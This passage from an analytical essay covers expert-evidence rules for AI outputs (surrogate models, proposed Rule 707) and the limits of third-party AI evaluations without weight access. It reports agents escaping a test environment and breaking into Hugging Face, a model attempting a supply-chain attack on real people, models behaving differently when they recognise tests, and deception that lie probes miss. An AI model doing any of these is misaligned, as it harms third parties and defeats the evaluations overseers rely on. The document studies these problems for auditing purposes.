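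Those criticisms are much stronger against the opinions on factor and cause than against a corrected average. Survey statisticians have long used a model to predict everyone's answer and then corrected the total with a smaller sample of real answers. Economists have modelled employers' decisions for courts for decades, as in *Bazemore*. The result may therefore depend on how the judge defines the field. The vendor will say the field is reconstructing closed AI systems from their outputs, where experts are few and divided. The applicant will say it is statistics, which is the better argument for the opinion on rates.

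### Three rulings on the screener

The judge should admit the testimony about rates, with limits. It is the strongest candidate because it is about an average, which the expert can check against the screener's real answers. It also doesn't depend much on the surrogate. If the judge excluded the surrogate, the expert could still show a gap by counting those answers.

The vendor could fairly argue that the count makes the surrogate unnecessary. That is a reason for the applicant to present the count instead, but not a strong reason to exclude the corrected estimate.

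The judge should limit the opinion to the version and the kinds of application that the expert tested. The applicant also needs some evidence that the screener didn't change between March and May, such as the vendor's release notes. The ruling would be different if the correction had reduced the gap to zero. An expert who still testified to the surrogate's raw 6-point gap would then be contradicting their own data.

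This factor favors exclusion on this record. A surrogate that relies on ZIP codes would match the log as well as one that relies on names, so the judge would have only the expert's word for choosing between them. Under *Joiner*, a judge may exclude an opinion with that kind of gap between the data and the conclusion.

This opinion needs evidence from paired applications sent to the screener itself. Suppose the expert had sent 200 pairs in May, using many different names, and the applications in each pair differed only in the name. If 30 pairs had received different results, and the application with the group A name had done better in all 30, the judge should let the expert say that changing the name changed the answer.

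Now that the March version is gone, the expert could send the pairs to the June version. The applicant would then have to show that the June results also apply to the March version, perhaps with testimony from the vendor's engineers that the June update didn't change how the screener handles names. Without such evidence, the judge should exclude the results as evidence about the March version, however clear they are.

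**A court would probably exclude the surrogate as evidence of what caused a rejection.** Suppose the surrogate rejects the applicant's original application but advances a copy with a group A name. The expert has found that the surrogate gives the right answer for 80% of applications this close to the borderline. The applicant's lawyer argues that 80% is well above "more likely than not".

That argument ignores how rarely a name changes the result. Take 1,000 rejected members of group B with applications like this one, and suppose that the screener would have advanced 100 of them under a group A name. If the surrogate gets 20% of the renamed copies wrong, whichever answer is correct, the results are:

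| | Screener would advance the renamed copy | Screener would still reject it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Surrogate advances the renamed copy | 80 | 180 | 260 |

The surrogate indicates that the name made the difference for 260 people, but this is true for only 80 of them. An expert who gave this opinion for each of the 260 would be wrong 69% of the time. Rule 702 does not require an opinion to be correct, but it is hard to call a method reliable for a conclusion it usually gets wrong.

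A surrogate with a 5% error rate on these applications would be right about 95 of 140 people, or 68%. But the expert would have to measure that error rate on renamed applications near the borderline. They would also have to know how often a name changes the screener's answer, which they can't learn without the missing pairs. Even then, the screener might have misread the applicant's file, or the employer might have had its own reason to reject them.

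Excluding this opinion doesn't necessarily end the applicant's case. The expert couldn't tell jurors that the surrogate proved why the applicant was rejected, but the jury could still consider the difference in rates alongside other evidence, such as emails or the records of similar applicants whom the employer hired.

### Proposed Rule 707

All three rulings assume that an expert presents the surrogate. The federal judiciary's rulemakers have been working on AI output that a party offers without an expert. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a face recognition program but has no idea how it works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to such a witness, so unreliable output might reach the jury without the usual screening.

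Proposed Rule 707 is meant to close that gap. The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The draft applied Rule 702's four conditions to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if it would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. It exempted "simple scientific instruments".

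The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline in February 2026. Only three supported the rule without reservation, while 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The main objections were:

- **Scope.** Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and some found the exception for simple instruments too vague.
- **A way around experts.** The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, argued that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.
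- **Timing.** In written testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness considered it improbable that anyone would offer such output without an expert.
- **The link to Rule 702.** Some wanted separate standards for AI. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, objected that an expert who relied on AI would then face two sets of standards.

The rule also had supporters. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707* endorsed it because AI output often works like expert testimony. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

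At its meeting on May 7, 2026, the committee considered three new versions. One would have required an expert to establish reliability, and another would have required an expert at trial as well. Members preferred the third, which has five parts:

- (a) The party offering AI output without an expert must establish the same four conditions as in Rule 702.
- (b) This ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in "exceptional circumstances" the judge may rely on other proof.
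- (c) The other side must get reasonable notice.
- (d) The rule does not cover facts that a judge may accept without proof. The committee discussed distances from Google Maps as an example.
- (e) "Artificial intelligence" replaces "machine-generated", with a definition from a 2020 statute.

Part (b) could allow strong validation studies to take the place of an expert at the admissibility stage.

The committee decided not to publish this version for comment yet because members first wanted to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers. The Justice Department's representative said the department would rather have no Rule 707, because the problem had not yet appeared in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years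 from taking effect.

The committee scheduled its next meeting for October 15 in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, asked the committee to discuss whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. By early November, officials were slowly moving towards shelving the AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Rule 707 remains a proposal, so no court has to apply it.

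### What Rule 707 would change for a surrogate

Rule 707 would not directly affect a surrogate presented by an expert. Furman writes that Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert uses AI to reach a conclusion. Rule 707 would matter if the applicant tried to save money by having a paralegal run the surrogate and read out the 6-point gap. The applicant would then have to meet the same four conditions, and would ordinarily need an expert to do so.

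Rule 707 would probably also apply if the employer offered the screener's low score, without an expert to support it, as proof that the applicant was unqualified. It probably wouldn't apply to the screener's answers in the expert's log, because the applicant offers those to show what the screener did, not as a sound opinion about anyone's ability to do the job.

The committee's draft note on Rule 707 has no legal force, but a judge could borrow its questions for a Rule 702 hearing:

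| Question in the draft note | The same question about the surrogate |
|---|---|
| Does the training data represent the population in the case? | Do the 8,000 training applications resemble the employer's applicants? |
| Has anyone validated the process in similar circumstances? | Did the held-out answers come from the right version and the right kinds of job? |
| What records exist, and can anyone reproduce or audit the output? | Can the vendor's expert rerun the analysis and get the same gap? |
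| Have independent people evaluated the system, and do they and the opponent have access to it? | Has anyone besides the expert tested the surrogate, and does the vendor have a copy? |
| Does the opponent know enough about how and why the process works? | Has the expert disclosed the code, the settings and the discarded surrogates? |

The surrogate can do well on most of these, but it is weak on independent evaluation unless the vendor's expert or a neutral specialist tests it. The screener would do much worse if the employer relied on its score, because outsiders can't examine it.

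The draft note also says that judges should usually treat an AI process that nobody can explain as unreliable, unless an expert describes how its developers trained it and shows, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. By that standard, the applicant's expert could use a complicated neural network as the surrogate when giving the opinion on rates, because the held-out queries show how well it works. Those queries would not be enough to support the opinion on the factor, which needs an explanation of the screener's answers.

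### Bellin's argument for using hearsay rules

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, agrees with the committee that existing rules already cover experts. He argues in a forthcoming *Harvard Law Review* article that testifying experts must already show that any AI tools they rely on are reliable, according to the abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). He sees a gap only where other witnesses repeat what an AI system told them. For example, no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

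Bellin writes in the abstract that Rule 707 failed to survive public comment. This slightly overstates what happened, since the committee revised the rule and kept it under study, but the later news makes the description look more accurate than it did in May.

Bellin would fill the gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts, and judges exclude it unless an exception applies. The officer's testimony about ChatGPT would then be hearsay. Some AI output would still be admissible, and Bellin thinks the hearsay rules are well suited to separating good AI evidence from bad.

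The change would probably make little difference to the applicant's expert. The screener's recorded answers would still not be hearsay when the applicant offers them only to show how the screener behaves. The surrogate's answers might be hearsay, because the expert treats each one as a true prediction of what the screener would do. But Federal Rule of Evidence 703 lets experts rely on inadmissible hearsay if others in their field would reasonably rely on that kind of information, though it strictly limits how much of it they may reveal to the jury. The expert could still testify to the 6-point gap, but might not be able to show jurors the surrogate's million answers.

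## What third-party evaluations can establish without the weights

The applicant's expert asks how one screener treats two groups. Other outsiders ask broader questions, such as whether a chatbot lies or whether a coding agent destroys files, and most can't see the weights either. A third-party evaluation is an assessment of an AI system by people outside the company that built or runs it. Most don't involve a surrogate, but the evaluators still have to infer how the system would respond to queries that nobody sent.

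### From test tasks to a general claim

Suppose a research group wants to know how often a company's coding agent deletes files that the user told it to leave alone. (An agent is an AI model that takes actions, such as running commands, as well as writing text.) The group goes through four steps:

1. Choose tasks. It writes 400 programming jobs, each with some protected files.
2. Elicit the behaviour. It gives the agent each job, with the tools and instructions a real user would provide.
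3. Score the outputs. A program checks whether any protected file is missing. For less clear-cut behaviour, people or another AI model do the scoring.
4. Generalise. The agent deleted protected files in 6 jobs, so the group estimates that it does this in 1.5% of jobs like these.

The 95% interval is roughly 0.6% to 3.2%, but it applies to real users only if the 400 jobs are like random draws from real work, rather than harder or stranger. A scoring program that wrongly flags 1% of harmless jobs would produce about four false alarms in 400, which could account for most of the six flagged jobs.

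Elicitation matters most for claims that a system *can't* do something. A model that succeeds at a hard task in 10% of attempts will probably fail in a single attempt but has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

The group didn't train a second model, so it has no disagreement rate to report or imitation errors to correct. Its result is like the count of the screener's held-out answers, which was stronger evidence than the uncorrected surrogate. Some evaluators do use surrogates. Hartmann and colleagues' BAFA method trains one, and Liu and Yang had a language model write one.

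Other evaluators train a model on a system's outputs to predict one fact about the system, such as whether a given reply is a lie. Researchers often call such a model a probe. A probe doesn't imitate the system, so it isn't a surrogate, but the evaluator still has to test it on held-out cases.

### Levels of access

Evaluators contrast black-box access with "white-box" access to the weights and internal computations, and call anything in between "gray-box". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies with the most capable models. A higher level means more confidence in the audit's conclusions, and it requires more access:

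| Level | Duration | Main access | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, its written reasoning, its raw scores for possible outputs, a way to switch off safety filters, and some internal information | Early pilots had taken place |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access, samples of training and testing logs, internal safety documents and staff interviews | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
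| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models and authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4: very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance, enough to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

Even level 1 offers far more than the applicant's expert has. The switch for the safety filters, for example, matters because many products combine a model with separate filters. If a chatbot won't explain how to make a poison, a member of the public can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. At level 2, auditors would also use statistical signatures to check that the model they tested is the one the public gets.

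Brundage and colleagues say audits at the two lower levels can catch a company's honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit from deeper access. But the limitation is real, since an auditor who relies on documents the company chose can hardly be sure it left nothing out.

In December 2025, most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have, according to Brundage and colleagues. By late 2026 a few had considerably more, on very different terms:

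- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).
- Three researchers at the evaluation organisation METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report using only the company's internal version of it. Anthropic could veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain. They expect different terms in future.
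- After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public, according to Goyal and colleagues.

These arrangements are hard to rank on a single scale. METR's reviewers based their review only on a confidential report, while members of the public could query Anthropic's released models but not read the report. An evaluator can also have good access but little independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes a standard called AEF-1, under which evaluators must at least be able to make open-ended queries and should ideally have access to a model's internals. They must also have enough time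 and computing power, and control over their methods and how the results are presented. METR's reviewers seem not to have fully met the requirement for control, because they needed Anthropic's permission to publish.

Adan and colleagues also found that in three joint tests by government AI institutes, the institutes leading each test ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for one test, but there is no record of it running a model. An institute that didn't run the models might not be able to repeat the test if it doubted the result.

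One proposal is to put evaluators inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests they could examine internal safety procedures, records of how quickly models are improving, and models that a company keeps for its own use, which outsiders can't query. Goyal and colleagues see a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and a larger number of outsiders with less access but more independence.

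### How much does seeing inside help?

Adan and colleagues read the argument of *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) as implying that even an evaluator who fully controls a test's design can't rigorously assess many safety-relevant properties through queries alone.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice only when a message contains one rare phrase. An evaluator could send a million varied messages without the phrase and get only safe answers. Someone with the weights could search for inputs that change the model's behaviour, or look for internal signs of the trigger, though neither is sure to succeed.

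Others have called black-box access a necessary minimum, or argued that the right level depends on the research. All of these views could be true at once, and none of them says how much an evaluator gains from each extra kind of access. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this on three tasks. In each, an auditor trains a probe, and the study varies three resources:

- access to the model, from its final output through its raw scores to its hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its computation;
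- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts;
- computing power, measured by the size of the probe.

They trained each combination 64 times with different random starting points. Because they knew the right answers, they could compare the probes' errors across combinations.

The first task was to estimate the gap in average predictions between two groups. More queries and a larger probe each helped more than access to the model's internal layers did, and the larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. With 100 queries and a large probe, access to the internal layers made little difference.

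### Detecting false answers from the company

The second task was to catch a company that gives an auditor false answers. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who receives one input but returns the model's response to another. To make the substitution hard to spot, they used the most similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. In the screener case, the vendor might receive a group B application that the screener rejects and return the "advance" that the screener gave a nearly identical application.

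Goyal and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the same quantity as the AUC that BAFA estimated. Here, AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

With only the model's bare predictions, the probes stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Averaged over the different budgets, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05. With full access, the probes therefore reached about 0.69, which is better than guessing but far from proof that a company cheated. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data added little.

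The 0.50 makes sense, because a bare "advance" contains no information about the application it came from. To tell that the "advance" is wrong, the auditor has to know what the system would really have answered. Goyal and colleagues point out that the probe would have to learn the audited model itself. A surrogate does roughly that, but their probes had to work on models they weren't trained on.

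An auditor can't tell from the suspect answers alone whether they are false, but the result doesn't rule out detecting false answers from outside. Like the applicant's expert, the auditor could compare the suspect answers with answers from ordinary users' accounts, or train a surrogate on the ordinary users' answers and look for an unusual number of mismatches.

### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with public weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Users asked each model whether a statement was true or false, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the hidden instructions.

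| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

These are average AUROCs, and the 0.73 is calculated from the reported gain of about 0.17 from extra data. An auditor with thirty times as many transcripts but no access to hidden layers did slightly worse than one who could see a single layer. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company could therefore give an auditor most of what the auditor needs for this task without handing over the weights.

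Results differed across the four models. Using only the text of replies, the probe reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from Mistral. The Mistral model was also the only one for which more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. An access rule based on the Gemma results might therefore require too little access.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 can also flag far more honest replies than lies when lies are rare. It might catch 80% of lies while flagging about 17% of honest replies. If one reply in 100 is a lie, then out of 10,000 replies it would flag 80 lies and nearly 1,700 honest replies.

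A bigger problem is that the probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included models claiming not to know something when the user had harmful intentions, and models describing themselves falsely. When models lied by choosing a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions, the probes were no better than chance, at 0.49 for Meta's Llama and 0.47 for Mistral's model. Training on more data tended to make the probes slightly worse on new lies, probably because they learned details specific to the original kind.

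An evaluator who reported "our detector separates lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.99" would be right about the test but could be badly wrong about the deployed system. This is the same mistake as fitting a surrogate to warehouse job applications and then applying it to driver applications, and access to the hidden layers doesn't prevent it.

The figures also call for caution because the first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, which might behave quite differently from a commercial screener. Goyal and colleagues' charts of resource trade-offs also show the best of 64 runs, as measured on the test data, so a single auditor should expect somewhat worse results.

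The value of access to the weights depends mainly on what the claim is about. Anyone who collects enough outputs can measure a gap in selection rates. But whether a reply is a lie depends partly on what the model would otherwise have answered. Two models can give the same false reply, one because it has the fact wrong and the other because it was instructed to deceive. The text alone may not distinguish them, though patterns across many replies can help. Goyal and colleagues cite other research in which white-box lie detectors only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

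### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested the value of access more directly with an auditing game in which four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

The game supports Casper and colleagues' position, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the weights. The successful teams also had the training data, and reading that might have been enough. Only one team was limited to queries, so its failure may also have been partly due to skill or luck. A cleaner comparison would give some teams only the weights and others only the training data, with several teams in each condition.

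AISI published a related game in December 2025 that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). Detecting sandbagging is a different problem from finding a hidden objective, so this game can't confirm or refute the first result.

### When the model recognises the test

The applicant's expert had to worry that the vendor would recognise test accounts and give them fairer answers. A capable language model may recognise a test and behave differently without any action by the vendor. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

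*EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains why results can be biased in either direction when a model detects that it is being evaluated. The model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

In one of AISI's tests before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, 凤凰网 reports. That doesn't mean it concluded that it was in one 96% of the time, still less that it changed its behaviour that often. But suppose a model does change. Say it misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but only 1% of tasks where it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 96% of an evaluator's tasks and never in real use. The evaluator will measure

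0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 5% = 1.2%

which is less than a quarter of the real rate. Running ten times as many tasks would only give a narrower interval around the wrong number.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which examines how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved its results in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

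A small experiment on the forum LessWrong at first seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. But the line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so it may have worked by suggesting a purpose, as in OpenAI's study. peralice calls the results very tentative and chose this line because it seemed the most telling.

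### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model's replies or written reasoning mention a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a low count proves little, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

AISI's other results make such silence even less informative. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when instructed to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

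Companies can look at a model's internals instead. At Anthropic, an investigator with tools for reading Mythos 5.2's internal states went through transcripts of the model's behavioural audits, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that the readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. That happened in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The LessWrong critic cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the audit's results for the effect of test awareness.

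Apollo Research (2026), which carries out evaluations itself, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access so that they can try to suppress a model's internal representation of being in a test and see whether its behaviour changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which this kind of intervention made a model act more as it would in deployment. It also describes a third-party evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

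Evaluation awareness undermines some findings more than others. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (compromising software or services that other people rely on) against real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on unsound grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

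They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the targets as simulated. That seems right if the claim is that a model is *capable* of behaving this way. But the behaviour doesn't show how often the model would do so in real use, particularly since the models in OpenAI's study did worse in tests.

Outside evaluators can make their tests more realistic without the weights. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use. In simulated deployments, the rates were within 2.6 times those in real use. An outside evaluator could try the same approach, but would need records of what real users ask, which the company usually holds.

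## Applying the reliability tests to third-party evaluations

Suppose a coding agent deletes a business's files, and the business sues the company that sells the agent. The research group that found protected files missing after 6 of its 400 test jobs testifies for the business. The company has since updated the agent, and it calls another outside evaluator, who ran 300 jobs on the new version and found every protected file intact. Between them, the two experts want to give three opinions:

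- **Occurrence:** the old version deleted files that the user had told it to leave alone.
- **Rate:** it did so in about 1.5% of real jobs.
- **Absence:** the new version doesn't do it.

The objection that an expert did not see the weights applies equally to both experts. But the three opinions differ greatly in how well they satisfy Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors. This analysis, like that of the surrogate, relies on analogy rather than precedent.

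### A single recorded failure

One well-documented run can be sufficient data for the opinion on occurrence, because that opinion is only about what happened in that run. The company's lawyers can still argue that the scoring program looked in the wrong folder, that the instructions were ambiguous, or that the researchers used settings that no customer has. These objections are easy to check. A person can read the logs of all six failures, and if the company has kept the old version, its own expert can rerun the same jobs.

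The relevant error rate is how often the group's procedure reports a failure that didn't happen. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why one confirmed failure is such strong evidence of what a system can do. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) If the procedure falsely reports a failure 1% of the time, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the agent is capable of the behaviour by about 100. When the behaviour is rare, a clean result hardly changes those odds, because an agent capable of it would usually pass too.

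Under Rule 702(d), the expert should testify only about what the agent did under the test conditions. The six deletions make it more plausible that the agent deleted this business's files, but they don't show that it did.

### A rate, and what it is a rate of

If the group drew its 400 jobs at random from real projects, a judge should probably admit the opinion on the rate. If the researchers invented the jobs to be difficult, the expert should say "1.5% of jobs like these" and not apply the rate to real users. The 95% interval, 0.6% to 3.2%, addresses *Daubert*'s error-rate factor, but it accounts only for chance in which jobs the group drew.

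The expert also has to say what they counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 harmful prompts and reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal to four of them, or 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the rate per response matters because users receive individual responses. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five bad responses, that rate was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The published figures are not enough to determine where in that range it fell.

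### What 300 clean jobs show

The opinion on absence is the hardest to support. If the new version fails in a fraction p of jobs, and the jobs are independent of each other, the chance of n clean jobs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 jobs the bound is about 1%, so the company's expert can say that the new version probably fails in fewer than 1% of jobs like these. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the new version "doesn't do it". If customers run a million jobs a month, a 1% failure rate would leave 10,000 of them with missing files.

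A likelihood ratio is another way to weigh the result. Here it is the probability that a harmless agent completes 300 clean jobs, which is 1, divided by the probability that an agent with a given failure rate does so:

| Failure rate of the harmful agent | Its chance of 300 clean jobs | Likelihood ratio favouring a harmless agent | Clean jobs needed for a 95% bound at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
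| 1 in 100 | 5% | 20 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 1.35 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 1.03 | 29,956 |

The same test is good evidence against a 1% failure rate but almost worthless against a rate of 1 in 10,000. An expert who testified only to "a likelihood ratio of 20" would be reporting just the most favorable row. The chance that the agent is harmless also depends on the odds before the test, so a ratio of 20 doesn't mean that chance is 95%. If there were good reasons beforehand to put the odds at 9 to 1 that the update hadn't worked, there would still be a 31% chance afterwards that the agent fails 1% of the time.

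Kaur gets stricter figures by comparing a failure rate with half that rate instead of with zero:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

Kaur chose this comparison because safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction in harm. By this measure, 300 clean jobs favour a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by only 4.5 to 1. Reaching 10 to 1 takes 458 clean jobs, or 46,049 if the higher rate is 1 in 10,000 and the lower rate is half that. The expert can use either comparison but has to say which.

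Kaur finds that with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence (on a logarithmic scale) as a single failure. Both results favor a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because an evaluator would expect about five failures at 1% and two or three at 0.5%. The finding doesn't mean that a clean test outweighs a deletion that really happened.

The company might do better to claim that the update helped. If the update had changed nothing, there would be only about a 3% chance that all six failures came from the old version's 400 jobs. This assumes that the two evaluators used the same kinds of job and counted failures in the same way. A smaller difference would have been harder to detect. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires testing each version on about 3,679 prompts.

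Some evaluators decline to conclude from tests alone that a model lacks a capability. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 hard software tasks, hoping to put a quick upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR reported that the tasks could not provide a limit. METR still judged the model likely unable to "fully and reliably" automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends in earlier models and some information from Anthropic. That's a sensible way to form a view, but an expert who offered that judgment in court would have to defend its use of those trends as well as the tests.

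### Related jobs, AI judges and real users

Those figures assume 300 separate chances to fail. Test writers often produce many variations on a few templates, and an agent that handles one variation safely will probably handle the others. The usual correction is

effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of variations per template and ρ, normally between 0 and 1, measures how alike their results are. With 30 templates, ten variations of each and a ρ of 0.1, the 300 jobs are worth about 158, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 1.9%. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 30, and the bound is 9.5%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation, and that an expert should model the dependence directly where it matters.

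Attempts become even more dependent on each other when people adjust each one in light of the last. Kaur counts a whole campaign of a hundred such attempts as one trial, though one trial can be strong evidence. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. Its failure then favours the system being acceptable by 9 to 1. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, its failure favours that conclusion by only 1.5 to 1. A high success rate against unsafe systems therefore proves little about a red team's method unless someone has also tried it on acceptable systems. According to Kaur, companies routinely build models known to have a dangerous capability, but almost none report how often their tests bring it out.

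Evaluators increasingly use another AI model to score outputs, and a judge model that misses failures makes a clean result look better than it is. If the judge catches 80% of failures, the 1% bound becomes 1.25%. An evaluator can estimate the catch rate by planting known failures. A judge that caught 45 of 50 would have a true catch rate between 78% and 97%, so a cautious expert would use the low end and report a bound of about 1.3%. It is worse if the judge never catches a certain kind of failure. If it checks for missing files but ignores files that the agent has emptied, 30,000 clean jobs are no evidence of how often the agent empties files.

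When failures turn up, people can check a random sample of the judge model's scores and use the results to correct the overall rate, as the held-out queries did for the surrogate.

The gap between tests and real use can matter more than any of this. Suppose all 300 jobs involved small projects, but 20% of customers' jobs involve large ones. The test puts no limit on failures in large projects, so the overall rate could in principle be as high as 20.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%). That figure is implausible, but only evidence from outside the test can show that. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found that prompts within a set resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Some difference from ordinary queries is expected, because the prompts are meant to resemble attacks, and Kaur knows of no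 large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

A model that recognises tests could undermine the calculation. If it follows one cautious policy whenever a job looks like a test, 300 clean jobs are closer to one observation of that policy than to 300 observations of the model's general behaviour.

### Standards and peer review

Better reporting would help outsiders find these problems. Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for any clean result, including the unit of trial, the exact counts, the dependence between trials, and the strongest claim that the result supports. This is only one researcher's proposal, and current practice is far from it. In nine public documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to judge the dependence between trials.

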